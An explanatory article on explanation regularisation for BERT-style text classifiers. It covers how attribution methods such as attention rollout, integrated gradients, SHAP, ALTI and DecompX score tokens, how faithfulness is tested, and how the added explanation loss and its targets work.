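# Explanation regularisation: do models rely on the tokens they are trained to attend to?

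## What does it mean to train a model to attend to certain words?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review, or "hateful" or "normal" to a post. Classifiers usually learn from examples that people have labelled, but the labels don't show which words justify them, so a classifier can reach the right label using words that no person would accept as a reason for it. Explanation regularisation is a training method meant to prevent this. The classifier learns both from the labels and from the words that people marked as the reason for each label. An attribution method scores each word of the input by its contribution to the prediction, which indicates the words the classifier appears to use. An added loss, called the explanation loss, penalises the classifier where these scores differ from the human marks. Ferreira,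 Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, describe the hope that the classifier will come to rely on words that people find plausible, and so make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar text.

*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a four-word review, "I hate this movie". The label is negative, and the word that justifies it is "hate". Even for so short a text, defining what it would mean for a classifier to use that word takes some care.

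### From tokens to a label

Most of the classifiers in this research are transformers of the BERT family. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained their network to guess hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles, then adapted it to particular tasks with labelled examples. The network receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. "I hate this movie" is four tokens. BERT places an extra token in front of them, the classification token (CLS), which doesn't stand for any word. In the smaller version of BERT, each token enters as a list of 768 numbers (a vector), and 12 layers revise all the vectors, one layer after another.

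Attention is the step in each layer at which the positions exchange information. For each position, the layer computes a set of weights over all the positions, which add up to one, and mixes information from their vectors in those proportions. At the CLS position, one such set might be 0.6 for "hate", 0.2 for "movie" and 0.2 for everything else, so most of the mixture would come from the vector at the "hate" position. Each layer does this 12 times in parallel, in units called heads. Across 12 layers, one pass over the review produces 144 sets of attention weights for the CLS position alone, so "where the model attends" is ambiguous until researchers specify which layers and heads count. Herrewijnen and colleagues found little agreement on this among earlier researchers, some of whom trained every head in every layer and others only the last layer.

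In the transformer design of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which BERT follows, the network adds the mixture to the old vector through a residual connection, then rescales the sum. A position therefore keeps much of its earlier content even where a later layer's attention weights point elsewhere. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) points out that the attention weights alone don't capture this part of the flow. Each layer also mixes in information from other positions, so after a few layers the vector at "movie" partly describes the words around it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this mixing may be why attention weights often make poor explanations, since a large weight on the "movie" position is also a weight on information from other words.

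After the last layer, the classifier uses only the CLS vector, which an output layer turns into a probability for each label. "Hate" can therefore affect the label only through CLS. Information from "hate" can reach CLS in any of the 12 layers, either directly or through other tokens. For example, it may enter the "movie" vector at layer 3 and pass from there into CLS at layer 12.

### Where the marked words come from

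In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) proposed that people who label texts should also mark their reasons. A film review contains hundreds of words, and a learning program needs many examples to work out which ones account for its label, but a person who has just read the review already has a good idea. The researchers therefore asked annotators to highlight the words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film or not to see it, and called these passages rationales. The guidelines required convincing support for the label but expressly did not require completeness, so an annotator could skim a plot summary and miss something. One of the three researchers marked 1,800 reviews, averaging between eight and nine rationales each. For three of the four annotators they timed, labelling and highlighting together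 took roughly twice as long as labelling alone.

Their classifier was a linear support vector machine with one weight for each word in its vocabulary. For each training review, they made copies, each with one highlighted passage deleted, and required the model to be less confident about each copy than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent. The rest of the text mattered too, since an ordinary classifier trained on the highlighted passages alone did worse than one trained on the reviews with those passages cut out.

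Zaidan and colleagues required the model's prediction score to fall when the reason was removed. Explanation regularisation instead places a requirement on a set of attribution scores, and most of the doubts about the method come from that change.

Some rationales are generated by a rule instead of by asking a person for a reason. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) derived rationales this way from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of short snippets from film reviews with a sentiment rating for every phrase in each snippet's grammatical tree, from single words up to the whole snippet. Their algorithm works down from the top of the tree and marks a phrase if its rating is stronger, in either direction, than that of anything inside it. Suppose "hate" had a rating of −1.9 on their scale from −2 to 2, and "hate this movie" had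 −1.7. The algorithm would mark only "hate". If the two ratings were swapped, it would mark all three words. In one actual snippet, the marked words include "surprisingly sincere" and "awesome". By their count, the rule marks about 35 per cent of an SST snippet, whereas annotators' rationales cover about 11 per cent of a full-length film review. Ferreira and colleagues trained their classifiers on rule-based rationales of this kind.

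A human rationale, the set of tokens marked as the reason for a label, depends partly on the instructions given to annotators and on how their marks are later processed. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) built two versions of a hate speech dataset in which several people had marked the same posts, one with every word that anybody marked and one with only the words that everybody marked. DeYoung and colleagues gathered seven rationale datasets into a benchmark and measured agreement between annotators on six of them. Agreement was good but well short of unanimous, at 0.62 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

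Annotators also leave out relevant words. In a fact-checking example from Carton and colleagues, the highlighted words omitted the title of the album in question, and a model given only those words lost nearly all its confidence in its original answer. A classifier's use of some words outside the rationale is therefore not necessarily a flaw.

### Attention, attribution and dependence

Suppose a classifier labels "I hate this movie" negative, and someone says it did so because of "hate". They could mean three things. The first is that the attention weights at CLS, an intermediate quantity, are largest for "hate" in the layer they inspected. The second is that an attribution method gives "hate" the highest score. Some attribution methods return the attention weights, so for them the first two meanings are the same. Others use gradients, or trace contributions through all the layers, and can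 rank the words differently for the same sentence and classifier. The third is that the prediction depends on "hate", so the probability of "negative" would drop if the word were "love". This dependence is called reliance, and whether it exists doesn't depend on what any explanation shows.

Suppose that in the training data, unhappy reviewers always wrote "movie" and happy ones always wrote "film". A classifier could learn to predict the label from that word alone. For such a classifier, an attribution method that scored "hate" highest would be wrong, even though it would look right to anyone who read the sentence. The correct attribution would score "movie" highest, however absurd that looked.

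Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the usual terms for this contrast. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Both terms have a narrower sense for attribution scores, which are plausible to the extent that they agree with the human rationale and faithful to the extent that they reflect what the prediction depends on. In the invented case, high scores for "hate" are plausible but unfaithful, because the classifier does not rely on "hate" at all.

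Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with its help, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the model reached its answers. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because every explanation simplifies, and that the useful question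 is whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input.

DeYoung and colleagues say that agreement with human rationales measures plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on those words. To test reliance, they delete words and measure how far the predicted probability falls. This is a more direct test, but deleting words can leave broken sentences such as "I this movie". Kamp and colleagues note that a classifier may behave irregularly on such sentences for reasons unrelated to the missing word.

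### Putting a number on plausibility

Researchers commonly measure plausibility with a figure known as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Herrewijnen and colleagues put it in simpler terms: it is the chance that a randomly chosen rationale token has a higher score than a randomly chosen token outside the rationale. To compute it for one sentence, pair every rationale token with every other token, count the pairs in which the rationale token scores higher (a tie counts as half), and divide by the number of pairs. Suppose an attribution method returns these scores:

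| Token | I | hate | this | movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| In the rationale | no | yes | no | no |

"Hate" scores above "I" and "this" but below "movie", so it ranks higher in two of the three pairs and the plausibility AUC is 67 per cent. A score for "hate" above 0.45 would raise the AUC to 100 per cent, and a score below 0.10 would lower it to zero. Random scores give 50 per cent on average. A value well under 50 per cent means the method tends to rank the marked words below the others.

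The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If "hate" had 0.26 and the other tokens slightly less, the AUC would be 100 per cent, just as if "hate" had 0.97. The AUC can also be misleadingly high when few words are marked, which is partly why Ferreira and colleagues report two further measures. If a review has 100 tokens, two of them in the rationale, and ten unmarked tokens outscore both, the AUC is still 88/98, or about 90 per cent, although none of the ten highest-scoring tokens is marked. A high AUC is evidence only of plausibility, because an unfaithful attribution method could reach 100 per cent for the classifier that uses only the word "movie".

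### Shortcuts and unfamiliar data

The choice between "movie" and "film" in the invented case is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it. Real shortcuts are usually less clear-cut. Kamp and colleagues mention classifiers that should recognise arguments but instead rely on the vocabulary of particular topics. Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a shortcut by changing the punctuation of film reviews so that positive ones had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks.

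Testing on in-domain data, which comes from the same source as the training data, is a poor way to detect a shortcut, because the same quirk in the test texts leads the classifier to correct answers. Researchers therefore also test on out-of-domain data, which comes from a different source. Ferreira and colleagues trained on SST snippets averaging about 25 tokens, and tested on film reviews averaging 786, as well as on Amazon product reviews and Yelp business reviews. A classifier that depends on "hate" should still work on restaurant reviews, where one that depends on "movie" would have little evidence to use. Better out-of-domain results after explanation regularisation would be consistent with the classifier having come to rely on the marked words, but accuracy can improve for many other reasons.

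Attribution scores remain inconclusive evidence of which words a classifier relies on, even after it has been trained on them. Ferreira and colleagues call the attribution method used in the explanation loss "guided" and all others "non-guided". If the guided method's scores do not move towards the human rationale, the training has failed. If they do, the classifier may have come to depend on "hate", or it may have changed internally just enough for this one method to score "hate" highest while the label still depends on "movie". Does training a classifier until an attribution method scores the marked word highest also make the prediction depend on that word?

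## How do attribution methods trace a prediction back to its tokens?

Attribution methods differ mainly in how much of the network they use to calculate token scores. Ferreira and colleagues call a method local if it uses a single layer, and global if it traces contributions through all or most of the network back to the input tokens. Some papers, such as Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), instead call a method local if it explains the prediction for a single input, which global methods in Ferreira's sense also do.

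Some methods leave out parts of the network that can change the predicted label. One is the value vectors, the transformed copies of each position's vector that attention mixes across positions. Another is the feed-forward network, which follows attention in each layer and updates each position's vector separately with a non-linear function. The third is the classification head, the output layers that turn the final CLS vector into one score per label (a logit) and then into probabilities.

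### Attention in one layer and across layers

Top-layer attention is the simplest method and the standard local one. It takes the last layer's attention weights at the CLS position and averages them over the heads to score each token. The classifier computes these weights anyway, so the scores require almost no extra computation.

Attention weights can mislead even about the layer they come from, because a token with a large weight adds little if its value vector is small. Suppose CLS gives "this" a weight of 0.6 and "hate" a weight of 0.2, but the value vector for "this" has length 0.1 and the one for "hate" has length 1. "This" then adds a vector of length 0.06 and "hate" adds one of length 0.2, although "this" has the larger weight. Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in 2020, particularly for very frequent and uninformative words, according to *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals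 Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023).

Attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* introduced, is a global method that uses only attention weights. It starts from one table of weights per layer, averaged over the heads, in which row *i* lists how much position *i* attends to each position. Call this matrix *A*. To account for the residual connection, which carries each position's old vector forward, rollout mixes *A* half and half with the identity matrix *I*, in which every position attends only to itself. It then multiplies the results across all *L* layers:

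$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The CLS row of *R* holds the token scores. If CLS attends to "hate" with a weight of 0.6 in some layer, the adjusted weight is 0.3, and the adjusted weight from CLS to itself is at least 0.5. Multiplying the matrices adds up the contributions of every route from a token to CLS, and each contribution is the product of the adjusted weights along the route. For example, a step of 0.2 from "hate" to "movie" and a later step of 0.1 from "movie" to CLS add 0.02 to the score of "hate".

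"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tests rollout on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Each word was replaced in turn with a placeholder to measure how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout's advantage was much smaller for a sentiment classifier trained on SST snippets, where both methods were compared with gradients instead and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

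Rollout still leaves out the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the classification head. It also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) count as a drawback in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of each attention step's output comes from other positions rather than from the position's own content. In models like BERT, that share was well below half, so rollout probably overstates the mixing. Because rollout ignores the classification head, it can't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), an image study, notes that rollout's scores are the same whichever label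 the model predicts.

### Gradients

The gradient of a label's score says how much the score would change for a tiny change in each number of the input. Training software already computes gradients to adjust a network's weights, and the same procedure gives them for the token vectors. Input times gradient multiplies each number in a token's vector by its gradient and adds up the products. For a score *s* and a token *i* that enters the network as *d* numbers, the attribution is:

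$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} x_{ik}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

Suppose a model represents each token as two numbers, and its score for "negative" is a linear function that sums twice the first number minus the second over all tokens. The gradient is then (2, −1) for every token, so the gradient alone doesn't distinguish between them.

| Token | Input vector | Input times gradient | Attribution |
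|---|---|---|---|
| I | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 − 0.1 | 0.1 |
| hate | (0.9, −0.2) | 1.8 + 0.2 | 2.0 |
| this | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.2 − 0.2 | 0.0 |
| movie | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.8 − 0.3 | 0.5 |

The attributions add up to the score, 2.6. Replacing the vector for "hate" with zeros would lower the score by exactly 2.0. Input times gradient therefore gives a complete and correct account of a linear score that starts from zero. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe it as the natural extension of how practitioners have long debugged linear models, by multiplying each coefficient by its feature.

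Ferrando and colleagues also tested a version that takes the length of the vector of products instead of their sum. In the example, that would give "this" 0.28 and "I" 0.22, reversing their order, because the two products for "this" would no longer cancel out.

A classifier is not linear, and a gradient describes only how the output changes very close to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At *x* = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is zero and input times gradient assigns nothing to *x*, even though *x* alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a review contains enough negative words to make a classifier very confident, a slight change in any one of them may hardly move the score.

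Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids this by starting from a baseline input that represents the absence of information. For text, they recommend vectors of zeros. The method moves from the baseline to the real input in small, equal steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. The attributions add up to the difference between the scores for the input and the baseline, apart from a small error due to the finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to keep that error within 5 per cent.

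Both gradient methods are global, since the gradient passes back through the classification head, the feed-forward networks and the attention steps of every layer.

### Removing tokens in every possible order

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced, needs no access to the inside of the network. It is a perturbation method, meaning that it changes the input and records what happens to the output. Imagine adding the tokens of a text one at a time and noting how much each one changes the prediction when it arrives. The change depends on which tokens are already there, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. For a text with *n* tokens, the score of token *i* is:

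$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *S* runs over every set of tokens that doesn't contain *i*, *f* is the prediction when only those tokens are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in *S* come before *i*.

A model might give "positive" a probability of 0.8 for the review "not bad", 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.5 with neither word. Adding "not" first lowers the probability by 0.1, and adding "bad" then raises it by 0.4. Adding "bad" first lowers it by 0.4, and adding "not" then raises it by 0.7. Averaged over the two orders, "not" scores 0.3 and "bad" scores 0, which add up to the difference between 0.8 and 0.5. "Bad" scores zero because its effects in the two orders cancel out, but the prediction still depends on it, since deleting it from the review would halve the probability.

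A classifier needs some input in place of a missing word. Lundberg and Lee define *f(S)* as the average prediction over inputs that share the tokens in *S*, and approximate this average in practice. Computing the exact sum is also impractical for most texts, since a 25-token snippet has more than 33 million subsets. Their Kernel SHAP method evaluates a sample of the subsets and estimates all the scores together by weighted linear regression. Even so, according to *AtMan* (2023), SHAP and similar methods need several hundred thousand runs of the network, too many for large language models.

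Well-founded methods can also give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the input of 1, because slightly changing the other input would not affect the output at any point on the path from the baseline. Averaging over the orders in which the inputs can be raised from the baseline gives each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both have been raised. They call preferring one answer over the other somewhat subjective. So if two attribution methods give different results for a real classifier, that doesn't prove that one of them is wrong about the network.

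### Splitting the vectors inside the network

ALTI, from Ferrando and colleagues, keeps rollout's multiplication across layers but replaces the attention weights with better estimates of what each position contributes. Within a layer, the output of the attention step at one position is a sum of vectors, one from each position, plus a constant. Each vector reflects the attention weight, the value vector, the residual connection and the rescaling that follows. ALTI bases each position's contribution on how close its vector is to the complete output. The contribution is the sum of the absolute values of the output's numbers, minus the sum of the absolute differences between the output's numbers and the vector's.

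Suppose the output at CLS is (4, 2), which has size 6 and is the sum of (3, 1) from "hate" and (1, 1) from "movie". These vectors are at distances 2 and 4 from the output. Subtracting each distance from 6 gives contributions of 4 and 2, or 67 and 33 per cent. A vector whose distance from the output exceeds the output's size contributes zero. ALTI does this for every pair of positions, collects the percentages in one matrix per layer, and multiplies the matrices as rollout does.

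Earlier methods scored each token by the length of the vector it contributes, ignoring its direction. Ferrando and colleagues object that a long vector may point away from the output, and that a few unusually large numbers in BERT's vectors can dominate the length. Their method, ALTI, still leaves out the feed-forward networks and the classification head, so, like rollout, it doesn't give separate scores for each label.

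Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, also gave up the multiplication across layers. Reducing a contribution to a single percentage in each layer discards its direction, which later layers may depend on. DecompX instead keeps every vector divided into portions, one for each input token, and sends all the portions through the network:

1. At the input, each token's vector consists entirely of its own portion.
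2. In each attention step, the method mixes the portions with the same weights and transformations that the network applies to the whole vectors, and adds the portions that arrive through the residual connection.
3. In each feed-forward network, a non-linear function acts on the sum, and there is no single correct way to divide its result. DecompX divides it in proportion to the inputs. If the function turns a total of 4 into 3, every portion shrinks to three quarters, so portions of 3 and 1 become 2.25 and 0.75.
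4. After the last layer, the CLS vector is a sum of portions, one per token.

DecompX without the classification head stops here and scores each token by the length of its portion. These scores have no sign and are the same for every label. With the classification head, DecompX also sends the portions through the output layers and gives each token a positive or negative score for each label. The scores for a label add up to its logit.

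The total is therefore exact, but the division in step 3 is an approximation. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex rule might capture the non-linear functions more accurately, but they defend theirs as simple and successful in tests.

An example from the DecompX paper shows why including the classification head matters. A classifier correctly decides that one sentence follows from another. Earlier methods highlight the words "or bolted". According to DecompX with the head, those words matter little for this answer and count towards the answer that the sentences contradict each other.

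### Which methods can guide training?

| Method | Scope | Value vectors | Feed-forward networks | Classification head | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | local | left out | left out | left out | very low |
| Attention rollout | global | left out | left out | left out | low |
| Input times gradient | global | included | included | included | low |
| Integrated gradients | global | included | included | included | 20 to 300 gradients per text |
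| SHAP | global | included | included | included | very many runs per text |
| ALTI | global | included | left out | left out | high for long texts |
| DecompX without head | global | included | included | left out | high for long texts |
| DecompX with head | global | included | included | included | high for long texts |

Explanation regularisation needs attribution scores for every training text on every pass through the data. The scores must also be differentiable, meaning the training program can calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would change them. Ferreira and colleagues found three methods efficient enough for this: top-layer attention, rollout and input times gradient. Rollout adds only a few matrix multiplications to the normal run. Input times gradient requires differentiating a gradient, which is slower but still manageable.

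Ferreira and colleagues used ALTI and both versions of DecompX only for analysis, in large part because of the memory these methods need. DecompX stores a separate vector for every pair of tokens in each layer, which makes 625 vectors per layer for a snippet of 25 tokens and about 618,000 for a film review of 786. On a high-end graphics processor, ALTI and DecompX ran out of memory or took too long on the film reviews, even with only two texts at a time. When they annotated 50 Yelp reviews, they chose texts of at most 150 tokens so that every method would work.

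The computation that attribution methods require limits their use in guiding training, though this may change. A 2022 study by Ying and colleagues guided training with a perturbation method. More informative global methods have been suggested for later work, if they can be made efficient.

A loss on rollout scores acts directly on the attention weights in every layer, because the scores are products of those weights. A loss on top-layer attention acts directly only on the top layer's weights. It can still alter lower layers, because the top layer computes its weights from the vectors they produce, but it doesn't penalise them for using unmarked words. Ferreira and colleagues therefore expected global guidance, such as a loss on rollout scores, to restrict a classifier more strongly.

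### Testing a method by deleting words

An attribution method needs evidence of its own before its scores can count as evidence about a classifier. The common tests come from DeYoung and colleagues. They start from the tokens that a method scores highest, here called *r*, and the label *ŷ* that the classifier predicts for the full text *x*. Comprehensiveness is the fall in that label's probability when the top tokens are removed. Sufficiency is the fall when only the top tokens remain:

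$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid r)$$

A faithful method should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words hurts the prediction, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words nearly preserves it. Suppose a method ranks "hate" first in "I hate this movie" for two classifiers. One relies on "hate", and the other uses the shortcut from the previous section, in which "movie" signals an unhappy reviewer.

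| | Relies on "hate" | Relies on "movie" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "negative", full text | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Without "hate" | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Only "hate" | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Sufficiency | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The attribution is equally plausible in both columns, but only the left-hand classifier depends on the word. In practice, researchers repeat the test with different proportions of the text. Ferrando and colleagues, for instance, averaged over cut-offs of up to 50 per cent of the tokens.

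For BERT on SST snippets, Ferrando and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.074 for rollout, 0.223 for the better version of integrated gradients and 0.317 for ALTI. Sufficiency, where lower is better, ranked the three in the same order, at 0.270, 0.084 and 0.044. Rollout did poorly even though it covers all the layers. The estimate of what happens within each layer also made a large difference. When they kept the multiplication across layers but replaced ALTI's distances with the lengths of the contributed vectors, comprehensiveness fell to 0.134.

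Modarressi and colleagues replaced the top-ranked tokens with a mask symbol instead of deleting them, because BERT's original training included such symbols. On sentiment snippets, masking the tokens DecompX ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.627 on average, compared with 0.416 for ALTI and 0.340 for integrated gradients. Removing the classification head from DecompX hurt its results more than removing the feed-forward networks did.

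Both teams tested methods they had developed themselves. Ferreira and colleagues provide a useful check because they had no method of their own to promote and used a different network. They adjusted the tests for how the classifier responds to an empty text. In the left column above, if an empty text gave 0.50, the greatest possible fall would be 0.45, and the adjusted comprehensiveness would be 0.40 divided by 0.45, or 0.89. ALTI and the two versions of DecompX again did better than top-layer attention, rollout and input times gradient. These results justify giving ALTI and DecompX more weight than the methods that need little enough compute to use in training, although deletion tests also have flaws.

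### The dispute over attention

Attention weights were a popular form of explanation before anyone had tested them much. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that the weights give an incomplete picture of recurrent networks. These networks read a text word by word and carry a memory forward, so a word can affect the output through the memory without receiving any attention.

The dispute itself began in 2019, also over recurrent networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the original weights explain it. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith changed the attention weights and observed the effect on the output. Higher weights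 tended to matter more, but so unreliably that Serrano and Smith advised against treating them as a ranking of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by the term, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model rather than just swap in other weights after training, because a network learns its attention weights together with everything else. They trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different attention, and found that the substitute weights were less useful than the original ones when a simpler model used them. They concluded that the earlier experiments hadn't ruled attention out as an explanation, which is a weaker claim than saying that attention weights are faithful.

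Later researchers have cited the reply to support both sides. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* cites it for the view that attention can offer plausible and meaningful interpretations, while DeYoung and colleagues list it among the works showing that attention weights are not faithful explanations in general. The two readings are compatible, since an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

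In 2024 Ferreira and colleagues still described the evidence on whether attention weights are faithful to a model's decisions as conflicting, but research on transformers has largely moved away from this yes-or-no question. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) treats it as established that attention weights alone are not faithful, because they are only one part of each layer, and proposes a measure that covers the whole layer. Researchers still use rollout, but they make narrower claims about it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) specifies that words such as "influence" and "information flow" refer only to what rollout calculates from the attention weights, not to how the vectors inside the network change.

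## How does the added loss work?

A classifier normally learns by minimising a classification loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows as that probability falls. Explanation regularisation adds the explanation loss, multiplied by a number λ (lambda) that the researcher chooses:

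$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{expl}}$$

Joint training, the most common form of the method, minimises this weighted sum. Ferreira and colleagues also tried constrained training, which minimises the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss below a bound.

With top-layer attention as the guided method, one step of joint training on "I hate this movie" goes like this:

1. The network reads the review and gives "negative" a probability of, say, 0.70. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.70, or 0.36.
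2. The training program computes the top-layer attention scores. Suppose they are 0.25 for "I", 0.375 for "hate", 0.25 for "this" and 0.125 for "movie". (A real classifier also gives some weight to CLS itself and other special tokens, which this example ignores.)
3. A scoring function measures how far these four numbers are from the human rationale. With one common function the distance is 0.31, so if λ is 1 the total loss is 0.67.
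4. The program calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would change the total, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

The two losses affect each other only through the network weights they share. When attention is the guided method, the explanation loss doesn't involve the predicted label, so training could lower it even in a network with no output layer. Input times gradient differs because its scores are always for a particular label.

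Only step 3 uses the rationale, so the classifier needs rationales only during training. After training, it takes just the text as input.

### Turning marks into a target

A human rationale is a list of zeros and ones, here (0, 1, 0, 0). Attention weights add up to one, so if an annotator had marked both "hate" and "movie", no set of weights could match (0, 1, 0, 1). Researchers therefore convert the marks into a target that also adds up to one.

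Ferreira and colleagues divide each mark by the number of marked tokens, so (0, 1, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) and a single mark stays at 1. For input times gradient, whose scores needn't add up to one, they keep the original zeros and ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues instead apply the softmax function, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. This turns (0, 1, 0, 0) into (0.175, 0.475, 0.175, 0.175). They list Ferreira and colleagues among earlier users of softmax, but that team's paper describes dividing by the number of marked tokens.

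The choice makes a large difference to the loss. Mean absolute error, the function used in step 3, averages the differences between scores and target, ignoring their signs:

| Token | I | hate | this | movie | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | |
| Difference from (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Difference from the softmax target | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.075 |

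The error is about four times as large against the first target, although the classifier, the sentence and the marks are the same. The plausibility AUC is already 100 per cent, because "hate" outranks every other word, but both versions of the loss keep changing the attention weights. The first version reaches zero only when "hate" has all the attention, while the second reaches zero when "hate" has 0.475 and rises again if "hate" gets more. If "hate" had 0.9 and the other words shared the rest, the error against the softmax target would be about 0.21, nearly three times its current value.

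Softmax targets also become weaker as texts get longer. The target for a marked token is 2.718 times the target for an unmarked one, however many unmarked tokens there are. The film reviews that Herrewijnen and colleagues used averaged 489 tokens, 33 of them marked. In a review with those numbers, the softmax target gives the marked tokens a combined 16 per cent of the attention, whereas division gives them all of it. For an SST snippet of 22 tokens with 10 marked, also the averages in their data, the softmax share is 69 per cent. So on long reviews a classifier can match the softmax target perfectly while giving most of its attention to unmarked tokens.

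### Five ways to measure the distance

Researchers have used several scoring functions. In the formulas below, *a* is a token's attribution score, *h* is its target, and *n* is the number of tokens. For order loss, *m* is the highest score of any unmarked token.

| Scoring function | Formula | Loss against (0, 1, 0, 0) | Loss against softmax target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \lvert a_t - h_t\rvert$ | 0.313 | 0.075 |
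| Mean squared error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (a_t - h_t)^2$ | 0.133 | 0.006 |
| KL divergence | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t h_t \ln\frac{h_t}{a_t}$ | 0.245 | 0.012 |
| Order loss | $\sum_{t\ \text{marked}} \min\left(\frac{a_t}{m} - 1,\ 0\right)^2$ | 0 | not applicable |
| Attention mass | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\ \text{unmarked}} a_t$ | 0.156 | not applicable |

Mean absolute error gives a gradient of the same size for every token that is off target, while the gradient of mean squared error grows in proportion to the token's distance from its target. In the example, mean squared error therefore gives the largest gradient for "hate", which is furthest from its target of 1.

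KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. With a target of (0, 1, 0, 0), the terms for the unmarked words are zero, so the loss is ln(1/0.375) divided by 4. The loss grows without limit as the attention on a marked word approaches zero.

Order loss and attention mass use the marks directly. Order loss is zero when every marked token scores above every unmarked one, which is also when AUC is 100 per cent. If "hate" fell to 0.20 while the highest unmarked word had 0.25, the loss would be (0.20/0.25 − 1)², or 0.04. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) credit this function to Huang and colleagues (2021) and consider it useful when some marks are wrong. Attention mass, which Herrewijnen and colleagues adapted from earlier work, adds up the attention on unmarked words, so it doesn't depend on how the marked words share the rest.

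Joshi and colleagues compared six functions, including all of these except attention mass. Mean absolute error did best overall on unfamiliar sentiment data, but no function was consistently best on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They suggest that strict functions make a classifier overconfident about which tokens matter, and that order loss is too lax because it accepts scores for marked tokens that are barely higher than the rest. This may be right, but it doesn't explain why mean absolute error did well, since they count it among the strict functions and also say it strikes the best balance.

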